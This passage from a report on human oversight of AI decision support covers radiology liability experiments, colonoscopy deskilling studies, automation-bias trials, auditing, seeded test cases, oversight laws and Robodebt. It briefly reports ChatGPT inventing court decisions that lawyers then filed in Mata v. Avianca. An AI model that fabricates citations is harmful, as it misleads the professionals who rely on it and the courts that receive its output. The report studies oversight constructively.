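| AI found the bleed | Almost 75% |
| **Second experiment: AI found the bleed** | |
| One reading, after seeing the AI's result | 106 of 142 (75%) |
| Two readings, before and after seeing it | 74 of 140 (53%) |

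Jurors were harsher when the radiologist disagreed with a correct AI than when no AI was involved. This is partly reasonable, because the AI had given her a reason to look again. But jurors see only a rejection that proved wrong. If half of an AI's 100 flags are false, a good radiologist will reject about 50 of them, and none of those correct rejections will lead to a lawsuit.

Telling people the AI's error rate can correct this impression. Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that people who knew the error rate were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly contradicted the AI. He suspects that people otherwise overestimate AI's accuracy. If so, a hospital that never measures the tool's errors on its own patients deprives its radiologists of useful evidence.

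In the second experiment, an initial reading without AI lowered the share siding with the patient by 22 percentage points (plausible range about 11 to 33), bringing it close to the level when no AI was used. Both radiologists had seen the same flag and made the same mistake, but the one who read twice could show that she had formed her own view first.

Reading a scan before seeing the AI's advice may help the radiologist in court more than it helps the patient. In Pesapane's experiment with mammograms, reading first did little to stop radiologists from following wrong advice. Bernstein acknowledges that a second reading takes more time, and a hospital that adopts it mainly to win lawsuits may be using time that would prevent more errors elsewhere.

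The percentages do not predict real verdicts, because participants read short summaries online and decided alone, without hearing expert witnesses or debating with other jurors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* adds that most malpractice cases settle out of court. The effect of disagreement is still fairly credible, since nearly three quarters of jurors sided with the patient in both experiments when the radiologist had read the scan only with AI.

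### The safest choice for the person who signs

Agreeing with AI can also protect doctors from liability for the treatments they choose. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm after chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

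The 1,202 American participants gave these average ratings:

| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The study's 248 German physicians, who represented the experts on whom German courts rely, rated a doctor as more reasonable by 0.42 points when the AI supported the dose given, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.29 points. A doctor who gave a nonstandard dose therefore looked more reasonable if the AI had suggested it. The physicians also rated a doctor higher for accepting standard advice (6.03) than for rejecting it (5.31). The 1,358 German laypeople gave the AI's support less weight, especially for the nonstandard dose, where it added only 0.07 points.

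The American result agrees with *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), a study of 2,000 adults. This is evidence against the older worry that fear of lawsuits will stop doctors from using AI. But the same fear could make them follow it too readily, as when a radiologist orders another scan because of a flag she believes is false. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that patients then suffer the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and that everyone pays for them.

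Following the AI does not remove the risk entirely. Half of the mock jurors still sided with the patient when the radiologist and AI had both missed the bleed. Radiologists also disagree about who would be legally responsible for harm involving AI. In a European survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

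The same article notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. A rejected flag then stays on file where a lawyer could later find it, which gives the radiologist a reason to justify every rejection in writing. If she rejects 15 flags a day and spends two minutes explaining each, she has half an hour less to read scans. A short, specific reason, such as "old scar, unchanged since the 2023 scan", is useful. A standard paragraph pasted into every report gives colleagues no information about the case and probably won't persuade a court. The experiments measured jurors' reactions, so it remains unclear how much extra testing and writing the fear of liability causes.

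### Lawyers who could have checked

Sometimes the person who signs deserves most of the blame. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions invented by ChatGPT and stood by them when challenged. A lawyer can look up a case in a legal database within minutes and can refuse to file a document she has not checked. At three minutes per case, checking a brief that cites ten cases takes half an hour.

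Such filings have become common. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court cases involving AI-invented material contained more than 500 cases by November 2025 and was growing by several a day. If it has grown by three a day since then, it contains about 1,500 in October 2026. Many of these cases involve people who represented themselves, and courts did not always impose a penalty.

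Fining lawyers for a model's errors gives them a good reason to spend half an hour checking its output. But punishing a nurse who cannot recalculate a sepsis score, or a British caseworker who is not told that a model referred the claim, would do little to prevent the next error.

The bulk denials that former Cigna doctors described fall in between. If their account is accurate, each doctor should be held responsible for knowingly signing claims she had not read, and so should the company for a workload that made reading them impossible. Only the company could change the number of cases or doctors.

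### Laws that name a human decider

Several laws now require a person to make or oversee certain decisions. They differ in what that person has to do before signing.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. The insurer may not let the software base its determination only on data about a group of patients. The insurer must also review the tool's performance periodically and let the regulator inspect the tool.

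Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. Before an insurer denies care or payment because the treatment was not medically necessary, its medical director must review the denial individually and use independent medical judgement. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Because the rule covers any source, it applies whether or not a tool counts as AI, which was disputed in the case of Cigna's code-matching software.

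Both laws would forbid a doctor from signing a batch of such denials unread, but neither sets a minimum reading time or a maximum caseload. An insurer could still argue that a doctor considered a file in 20 seconds. The word "solely" in Arizona's law could also allow a director to rely almost entirely on the software and glance once at the record. Regulators could test such claims by comparing the time a doctor spent on each file with its length. Neither law generally protects patients in Medicare Advantage, because federal rules govern those plans.

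The EU's AI Act divides duties between vendor and deployer, which comes closer to matching responsibility with control. Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, reject a recommendation and stop the system.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). As the deployer, a hospital must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the tool and keep its logs. Breaching these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

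As written, Article 26 therefore requires a hospital to do more than give a junior doctor a login and a box to tick. But the Act does not specify how many minutes of review count as "necessary support", and Article 14 requires only that people be able to catch errors, not that they do. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, neither article protects overseers from reprisal.

These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026, Dennstädt and colleagues gave August 2026 as the deadline and cited a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. The EU then postponed the deadline. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical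 devices.

A hospital that installs triage software now could therefore use it for more than a year before the Act requires it to appoint a competent overseer. The hospital can settle much of this in its contract with the vendor instead. For example, the contract could require the vendor to report a known fault to all its customers within a day, and to release the records a radiologist would need to defend herself. The subpostmasters had no such access to what Fujitsu knew about Horizon's bugs.

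## Training professionals and keeping their skill

Time and authority are of little use to a reviewer who cannot tell that a recommendation is wrong. Reviewers need to be able to judge the case without AI, know where the system fails, and use the channels for disagreement. They can have any of these skills without the others. A nurse may be good at recognising sepsis but not know that the sepsis score is unreliable when a blood count is missing. Another nurse may know this but not know whom to call at night to get the alert paused.

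| Competence | How to teach it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the case unaided | Supervised work without AI on cases whose outcome is known | New cases with known answers, again without AI |
| Knowing where this system fails | The system's own misses and false alarms, and the conditions that cause them | A mix of right and wrong outputs, counting both the errors caught and the good advice rejected |
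| Using the channels for disagreement | Practising an override, an escalation and a request to stop the system | A drill that measures how long each one takes and whether the manual procedure works |

A test of whether someone knows the system's weaknesses has to include correct outputs, because a person who rejects everything will catch every error. It also needs many cases. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be between 48% and 86%. A short test can identify people who are struggling seriously but can't rank colleagues.

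### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken unaided judgement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

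Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. The equipment then switched the AI on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, while doctors were getting used to the tool.

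The adenoma detection rate in unaided procedures fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). If the drop is real, about 60 in every 1,000 patients left with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found if they had done the procedure a few months earlier.

Several facts support reading this as a loss of skill. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so their ability was unlikely to change much in six months for other reasons. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI.

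But the study was observational, and the patients changed along with the technology. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but 14.8% of younger ones. Age alone still cannot plausibly explain the result. The share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to lower the detection rate by six points, far more than a three-year drop in the median suggests. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate slightly.

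Workload is another possible explanation. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors hurried or tired. But the number rose mainly because Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the study's count. The suspension does strengthen the objection about patients, because people from a waiting list may differ in ways that the researchers did not record.

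Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. She also doubts that the findings apply directly to American doctors, who have a target detection rate of 35%. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by ones closer to the average.

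The results with the AI switched on are harder to interpret. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, which is 2.9 percentage points above their unaided rate in the same months but 3.1 points below their rate before the AI arrived (the latter difference could be due to chance). A change in patients or workload could have lowered both rates after the AI arrived, as could a loss of skill that also affected procedures done with AI.

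The doctors found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods, and they found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

The study is a credible warning, but three months is a very short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The doctors may instead have looked less carefully because they had come to expect help. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that reliance on AI leaves doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

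### Later studies of unaided detection

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that measured what happened after doctors stopped using AI. Each of the 13 doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 colonoscopies. The trial counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

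| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (still using AI on other days) |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The experienced Norwegian doctors showed no clear change. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a modest loss remains possible. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would fit both studies, as well as the idea that the Polish doctors had become less attentive but kept their skill.

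*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors for three years at a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

More worryingly, a letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors working without AI found more than twice as many invasive cancers as those working with it. The letter attributes this to AI drawing attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The study did not randomise patients, so the groups may have differed despite matching. The result is still a reason to test doctors' detection of serious lesions separately, because a doctor's overall detection rate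 could stay the same while she became worse at finding them.

### Doctors who followed errors after a course on AI

General training in AI does not reliably prevent people from following its mistakes. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

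Each doctor worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. They intended the errors to be identifiable by a trained doctor.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors who got error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies a loss of about 23 points on the cases with errors.

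Automation bias explains only part of that gap, because the comparison group had correct advice on every case and some of those doctors would have done worse without it. A group working without AI would have shown how much of the gap came from wrong advice and how much from missing good advice. The trial also had no group of untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the course helped, though the course may have prevented an even larger loss.

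The trial does show that a certificate from a 20-hour course is poor evidence that a doctor will catch a wrong recommendation. Knowing that language models make mistakes gives her no reason to doubt a particular answer, especially if it is fluent and she has no competing diagnosis. She needs to know either the medicine well enough to see the mistake or the kinds of cases this model gets wrong.

### Training on the system's real failures

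Failure-based training uses errors that the system has made. Radiologists who read mammograms with AI could study 50 cancers that their software left unmarked, alongside 50 that it found. They might learn that it tends to miss a certain kind of faint distortion, and search for that whenever it marks nothing. A benefits agency could show caseworkers which kinds of honest claimants its model most often flags. A software update may change which errors the system makes, so someone has to check the examples again with each new version.

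Some evidence from outside medicine supports this approach. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, J. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) had 24 people control a simulated industrial process with the help of software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The training reduced their complacency but did not remove it, and an experiment of that size cannot show whether they would keep checking as thoroughly after months of routine work.

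Professionals can also learn from feedback on their own overrides. Suppose a nurse dismissed 40 sepsis alerts last month and four of those patients turned out to have sepsis. If she sees the four charts, she can look for what she missed. She also needs feedback on the recommendations she accepted. Otherwise she will hear only about mistakes she made by disagreeing and may conclude that it is safer to agree. This feedback works best when it soon becomes clear whether the recommendation was right.

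In an outage rehearsal, staff work without the system for a planned period. They practise using their unaided judgement and the channels for disagreement, because they have to find the manual procedure, agree on who is in charge and decide which patients come first. A one-hour rehearsal for 12 staff takes 12 hours of working time, so a ward might manage one or two a year. The rehearsal won't teach them to recognise a plausible wrong answer, since the system gives no answers while it is off.

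Researchers do not know how much override feedback or outage rehearsals help people working with AI, or how long the benefits last. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that the benefits of working with AI depended partly on training, but that most studies measured only short-term task performance.

In his own research, which Spatola (2026) describes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, people who got direct answers from a system relied on it more over time and then failed to detect even obvious errors. He argues that agencies should train people in how they make decisions, rather than in how to operate the tool, and should test them after repeated use. Someone who passes a test on the last day of a course may fail it six months later, after seeing several thousand correct recommendations.

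### Novices who have never worked without AI

AI decision support can erode the skills of experienced professionals and may keep novices from ever acquiring them. Earlier generations learned by making a judgement, finding out that it was wrong and working out why. A trainee who sees the AI's answer first can skip making her own judgement. If the deployer also leaves the easy cases to the AI, the trainee loses the cases that beginners usually practise on.

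van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, warns that junior psychologists who follow AI's diagnoses without examining clients thoroughly may never develop basic clinical skills. This is a plausible argument drawn largely from other fields, and no long-term study of psychologists yet supports it.

Experiments suggest that less experienced people are easier to mislead. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 trainee radiologists judged written descriptions of breast-imaging cases, and those further along in training were much less prone to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). With so few participants, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

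*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* compared experienced and inexperienced clinicians. Participants diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident with the AI, but their confidence did not track the AI's accuracy, so a novice cannot rely on feeling doubtful to notice when the AI is wrong.

The results of the less experienced Norwegian doctors show how help from AI can be mistaken for learning. These doctors found polyps in 31.9% of procedures before they used AI and 39.5% with it. After the AI was removed, their rate was 36.3%, but the three doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few of the procedures in this phase. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the rate after removal was barely higher than before they used AI, so it is unclear whether their skill had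 improved.

It didn't clearly harm their skill either, but the test was limited. Those three doctors each did at most 25 procedures in the last phase, and the patients in that phase were older, which could have hidden a loss of skill. More than a year had also passed, during which trainees would normally improve, so a lack of progress could be a harm caused by using AI. Every participant had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so the results don't apply to someone who has used AI since her first day.

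*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot programme in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then practised diagnosis with a chatbot. A sensible next step would be to let trainees use AI on real cases only after they pass an unaided test of the same task, just as learner pilots must show that they can fly by hand. Trainees would work more slowly at first, and their patients would miss any benefit from the AI unless a supervisor also checked the case.

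### Practice without the AI

Professionals can keep up their unaided judgement by doing some cases without AI, by reading cases before they see its output, or by rotating through periods without it. The table estimates the time each method requires for 100 cases. It assumes that a case takes six minutes without AI and five with it, and that looking at the AI's output after an unaided reading adds a minute.

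| Arrangement | Total time | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| AI on every case | 500 minutes | None |
| One case in ten without AI | 510 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Unaided first reading of one case in ten, then the AI's output | 520 minutes | 20 minutes |
| One week in four without AI | 525 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Unaided first reading of every case, then the AI's output | 700 minutes | 200 minutes |

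Having professionals read one case in ten before they see the AI's output looks like the best option for the time it takes. It adds ten minutes compared with leaving the AI off, but the patient still benefits from the AI's output, and professionals find out at once where their reading differs from the AI's. The deployer should choose the cases at random, since professionals may pick the easy ones. In colonoscopy the burden is greater, because the doctor would have to examine the bowel a second time.

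Rotation has drawbacks. A department with three radiologists may not be able to spare one for a week of slower work, and patients seen that week lose the AI's help. If Pedersen and colleagues are right that the effect wears off, a break could restore a doctor's attention, but nobody has established how long the break must be.

The Polish study also gives reason to doubt that unaided cases are enough to maintain skill. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47% of their procedures without it, far more practice than any of the partial arrangements in the table would provide, but their detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, unaided practice did not prevent it, perhaps because the doctors got no feedback on their performance.

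Regular feedback on unaided results may therefore be as important as the practice itself. Zhou's unit at Stanford, which does not use AI for colonoscopy, reports each doctor's detection rates and inspection times and works with those whose rates are low. A unit that uses AI could report the rates with and without it separately. However, reliably detecting a fall from 28% to 22% would take roughly 800 unaided procedures before the change and 800 after it. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the first period, so a hospital could realistically detect such a fall across a department but not in one doctor.

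These measures are reasonable precautions, but none has yet been shown to work. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

### The AI-literacy duty in EU law

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. In its original form, it requires providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff who use AI have sufficient AI literacy. They must take into account what those staff already know, the setting in which they use the system and the people it affects. The duty covers AI systems in general, so it does not depend on the Act's high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed.

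In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a provision under which the Commission and member states would only encourage organisations to train their staff. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. A deployer should check the adopted wording of Article 4 before relying on guidance written for the original duty or the proposal, because the two differ on whether training is compulsory.

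Neither the original article nor the Commission's proposal sets a number of hours or requires a test. Under the original wording, a hospital that gave its doctors the 20-hour course from the Pakistani trial could have made a good case that it complied. Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to appoint competent overseers. This could be more demanding, because a hospital may have to show both that its overseers attended a course and that they can do the job.

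## Finding errors that nobody reported

Even a well-trained professional accepts some wrong recommendations without anyone noticing. In the earlier example, the careful reviewer agreed with the system in 9,510 cases, and 200 of those were silent errors. A manager who rechecked all 490 of her overrides would find 190 needless ones but none of the silent errors.

Errors are especially hard to trace when an AI tool fails to flag something. Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue in *MDEF-AI* that when the tool raises no alert and a clinician misses the diagnosis, the incident record shows the clinician's oversight but not the AI's involvement. Their example is software that finds 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. A hospital may require radiologists to record their own assessment before they see a flagged finding, but this precaution doesn't apply to the 5% of nodules that the software misses, because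 nothing is flagged.

They conclude that such precautions cannot protect against misplaced trust in the system when it flags nothing. That goes too far, because a hospital could require an unaided first reading for a random share of all scans, flagged or not. Their paper is also conceptual and has no incident data. But they are right that investigators cannot measure the AI's part in missed diagnoses if the records don't show that it was running.

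### Auditing agreements

To find unreported errors, a deployer has to recheck cases that look fine. It draws a random sample of cases where the professional accepted the recommendation, including those where the system flagged nothing. A second reviewer decides each case without seeing the AI's output or the first decision. If the two decisions differ, a third person with the whole file decides which was right. A smaller sample of overrides is also worth rechecking, because it can reveal good advice that staff rejected.

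If a share *p* of the accepted recommendations is wrong, the chance that *n* random cases contain no error is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. With *p* at 2%, roughly the careful reviewer's rate, an audit of 149 cases has just over a 95% chance of including at least one error. At six minutes a case, the second reviews take about 15 hours.

If an audit of *n* cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about *3/n* (at 95% confidence), which is 2% after 149 cases and 1% after 300. In a system that makes recommendations about 10,000 people, a 1% error rate affects 100 of them. Finding one error in 149 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 3.7%. Estimating a 2% rate to within one percentage point takes around 750 cases.

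These figures assume that the second reviewer recognises every error she meets. If she recognises only 70% of them, she needs to review 213 cases instead of 149.

The EDPS suggests in its checklist that deployers audit a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%, and include different outcomes, such as approvals and refusals. Including different outcomes is sensible, but a percentage is a poor guide to sample size. An office with 500 cases a year would check 50. If 2% of the 500 decisions were wrong, that sample would have only about a 65% chance of including an error. An agency with 100,000 cases would check 10,000, far more than it needs for an overall estimate.

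A random sample can easily miss an error that affects only a small group. Suppose claimants who live in shared houses make up 2% of cases, and the system is wrong about one in five of them and right about everyone else. An audit of 149 random cases has a 45% chance of including at least one of these errors, while an audit of 14 random cases from that group has a 95% chance. Deployers should therefore sample separately from any group they have reason to worry about.

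### Seeded cases in airport security

An audit needs a second reviewer because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In a seeded case, the deployer has planted the error, so it can see immediately whether the reviewer caught it. Airports have long done this with threat image projection. Software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button. If the threat was inserted, she immediately sees a message confirming this and examines the bag again without it. If nothing was inserted, staff inspect the bag further.

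The system records each screener's hit rate, the share of inserted threats they find. In the EU, screeners who fall below a minimum have to take extra training. The inserted threats also give screeners regular targets and feedback, which should counter the tendency to miss rare threats.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of those items, a smaller share than they found of the inserted images. A screener whose hit rate on the inserted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test, so the hit rate measures a real skill.

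Measuring one screener's performance reliably takes many test images. Reliability is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. It took about 100 images per screener to reach 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. If the score has consequences for the screener, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images depending on the half-year. The number of images needed rose over time because average hit rates passed 90%, leaving little difference between screeners. Screeners may have become better at the job or come to recognise the images.

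Most professionals would take much longer to see 100 seeded cases. If 2% of cases are seeded, a reviewer who handles 60 cases a day would need about four months, and a caseworker who handles ten a day would need about two years. Seeded cases will therefore usually provide more information about a team than about any one member.

Unrealistic tests are another difficulty. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from an airport. About a third of the images had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to search for the flaws instead of the threats. But the effect on scores seems small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi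 and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 other screeners on the same images and estimated that without the flaws that made threats easier to spot, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

A hospital or agency could seed cases by replacing the AI's recommendation in a real case with a wrong one, much as airports alter the image of a real bag, or by inserting a complete old case with a known answer. Altering a real case is more dangerous because a real person suffers the consequences if the reviewer accepts the wrong recommendation and the software fails to withdraw it. With complete old cases, the hospital or agency can also include correct recommendations and count how many the reviewer rejects. These rejections are false alarms, on which Buser and colleagues had no usable data.

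Either way, the software has to stop a seeded case before it triggers a treatment or payment, and keep it out of the model's training data. The EDPS accepts injected errors only where they neither impair reviewers' performance nor affect individuals. Seeded cases therefore suit desk work, such as reading scans or checking claims, better than bedside care, where a nurse who responds to a fictional patient keeps real patients waiting. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their hit rates. This may motivate screeners, but it also gives them a reason to learn what the tests look like and warn each other.

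### When only one choice has a visible outcome

People who make high-stakes decisions often can't find out whether they were right. Suppose software rates 1,000 defendants, and judges who follow it release 700 and detain 300. The court can count how many of the 700 commit an offence or miss their hearing, but it can't observe what the other 300 would have done if released, so it gets no evidence when a detention was wrong. An insurer that refuses to pay for a treatment has the same problem. It may learn that the patient got worse, but not whether the treatment would have helped.

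The missing outcomes also affect later versions of the software. If developers retrain it only on the 700 people whom judges released, it will have the least evidence about people like those the judges detained.

Follow-up can help find unreported errors when the outcome eventually becomes known. A hospital can look for patients who never triggered a sepsis alert but came back with sepsis within 30 days. Britain's welfare department already sends its caseworkers some benefit claims from a control group. If it picks those claims at random, it can also use the results to estimate how much fraud its model fails to flag.

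For refusals and detentions, the deployer can order a second review of a random sample. If a judge who has not seen the score reviews 50 of the 300 detentions and would have released 15, about 30% of the detentions are doubtful (plausible range 19% to 44%). The review only provides a second opinion, so releasing those 15 people and following what they do would give better evidence. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, it can also use the records of its more lenient judges to see what happened to people whom stricter judges would have detained.

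An insurer could go further and approve a random 2% of the borderline requests it would otherwise refuse, then see whether the patients benefited. If the treatments are low-risk, the only likely harm is the cost to the insurer. Refusing care or detaining people at random to collect data would be indefensible.

### What to record at the moment of decision

An auditor who reopens a case has to know what the professional saw. Files change after a decision, and updates replace models, so the deployer has to save a record of what the professional saw when the decision is made. The research on mistaken scores in Allegheny County depended on knowing which scores the workers had seen.

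| What to save | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| The input data, including gaps | Distinguish a wrong record from a wrong estimate |
| The model version and alert threshold | Find every case that the same version handled |
| The output, even a score too low for an alert | Identify the AI's part in a missed diagnosis |
| How long the professional had the file open | Pick out reviews too short to include reading it |
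| The decision and a short reason | Compare her reasoning with the evidence she had |

The time is the weakest of these measures, since a file can be open while nobody is reading it. A very short time can rule out a proper review, but a long one cannot establish that a review took place. Managers may also be tempted to turn the measure into a speed target, so the deployer should use it only for audits. The reviewer's reason is most useful if she gives it at once. An explanation she writes weeks later, after a complaint, may reflect the complaint more than what she remembers.

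### Protecting the person who reports a mistake

A professional who discovers an unreported error often made it herself, so reporting it means admitting that she signed a wrong decision. If her employer punishes her, her colleagues will keep quiet about their own errors.

American aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate aviation. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

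Voluntary reports cannot show how common an error is. If a hospital received 50 reports in one month and 100 in the next, its staff might have made more mistakes or become more willing to admit them. Reports are more useful for finding kinds of error that nobody had thought to look for.

Reporting about AI in American health care is more fragmented. Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, while clinicians may report voluntarily. These rules don't cover software that is exempt from device law. Hospitals have their own incident forms, but a missed sepsis case will appear on them as a clinician's mistake unless the form has a field for whether an AI tool was running. The hospital could fill in that field and the tool's score automatically from the decision record.

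### Robodebt

Robodebt, a faulty Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits, kept running even though hundreds of people challenged it and won. It began as a pilot in 2015, went online in September 2016 and ended in June 2020. It used simple arithmetic, not AI, and most cases involved no official, so it was closer to full automation than to decision support.

The scheme took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period. Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight over the year, so she would appear to have hidden $500 of income in every fortnight on benefits, although she had reported everything correctly.

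Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that before Robodebt, officials reviewed the most suspicious discrepancies by hand, often asking the person and the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt. The department's own lawyers had advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. For some periods, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the letters had no contact number and did not explain how the debt had arisen.

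People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022, 431 of its first-level decisions questioned the use of averaging, while about 114 accepted it. In March 2017 one member, Terry Carney, ruled the method unlawful. The department concluded it had no grounds to challenge his ruling, but it kept averaging because not every tribunal member had rejected the method. The department did not mention Carney's ruling to the tribunal in later cases.

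First-level hearings were private and the decisions unpublished, so the next person with a debt had no way of knowing that others had won. An appeal by the department would have moved the dispute to a level that usually publishes its decisions. In May 2018 someone in the department recommended against one such appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the later inquiry as finding that this silence shielded the government from bad publicity.

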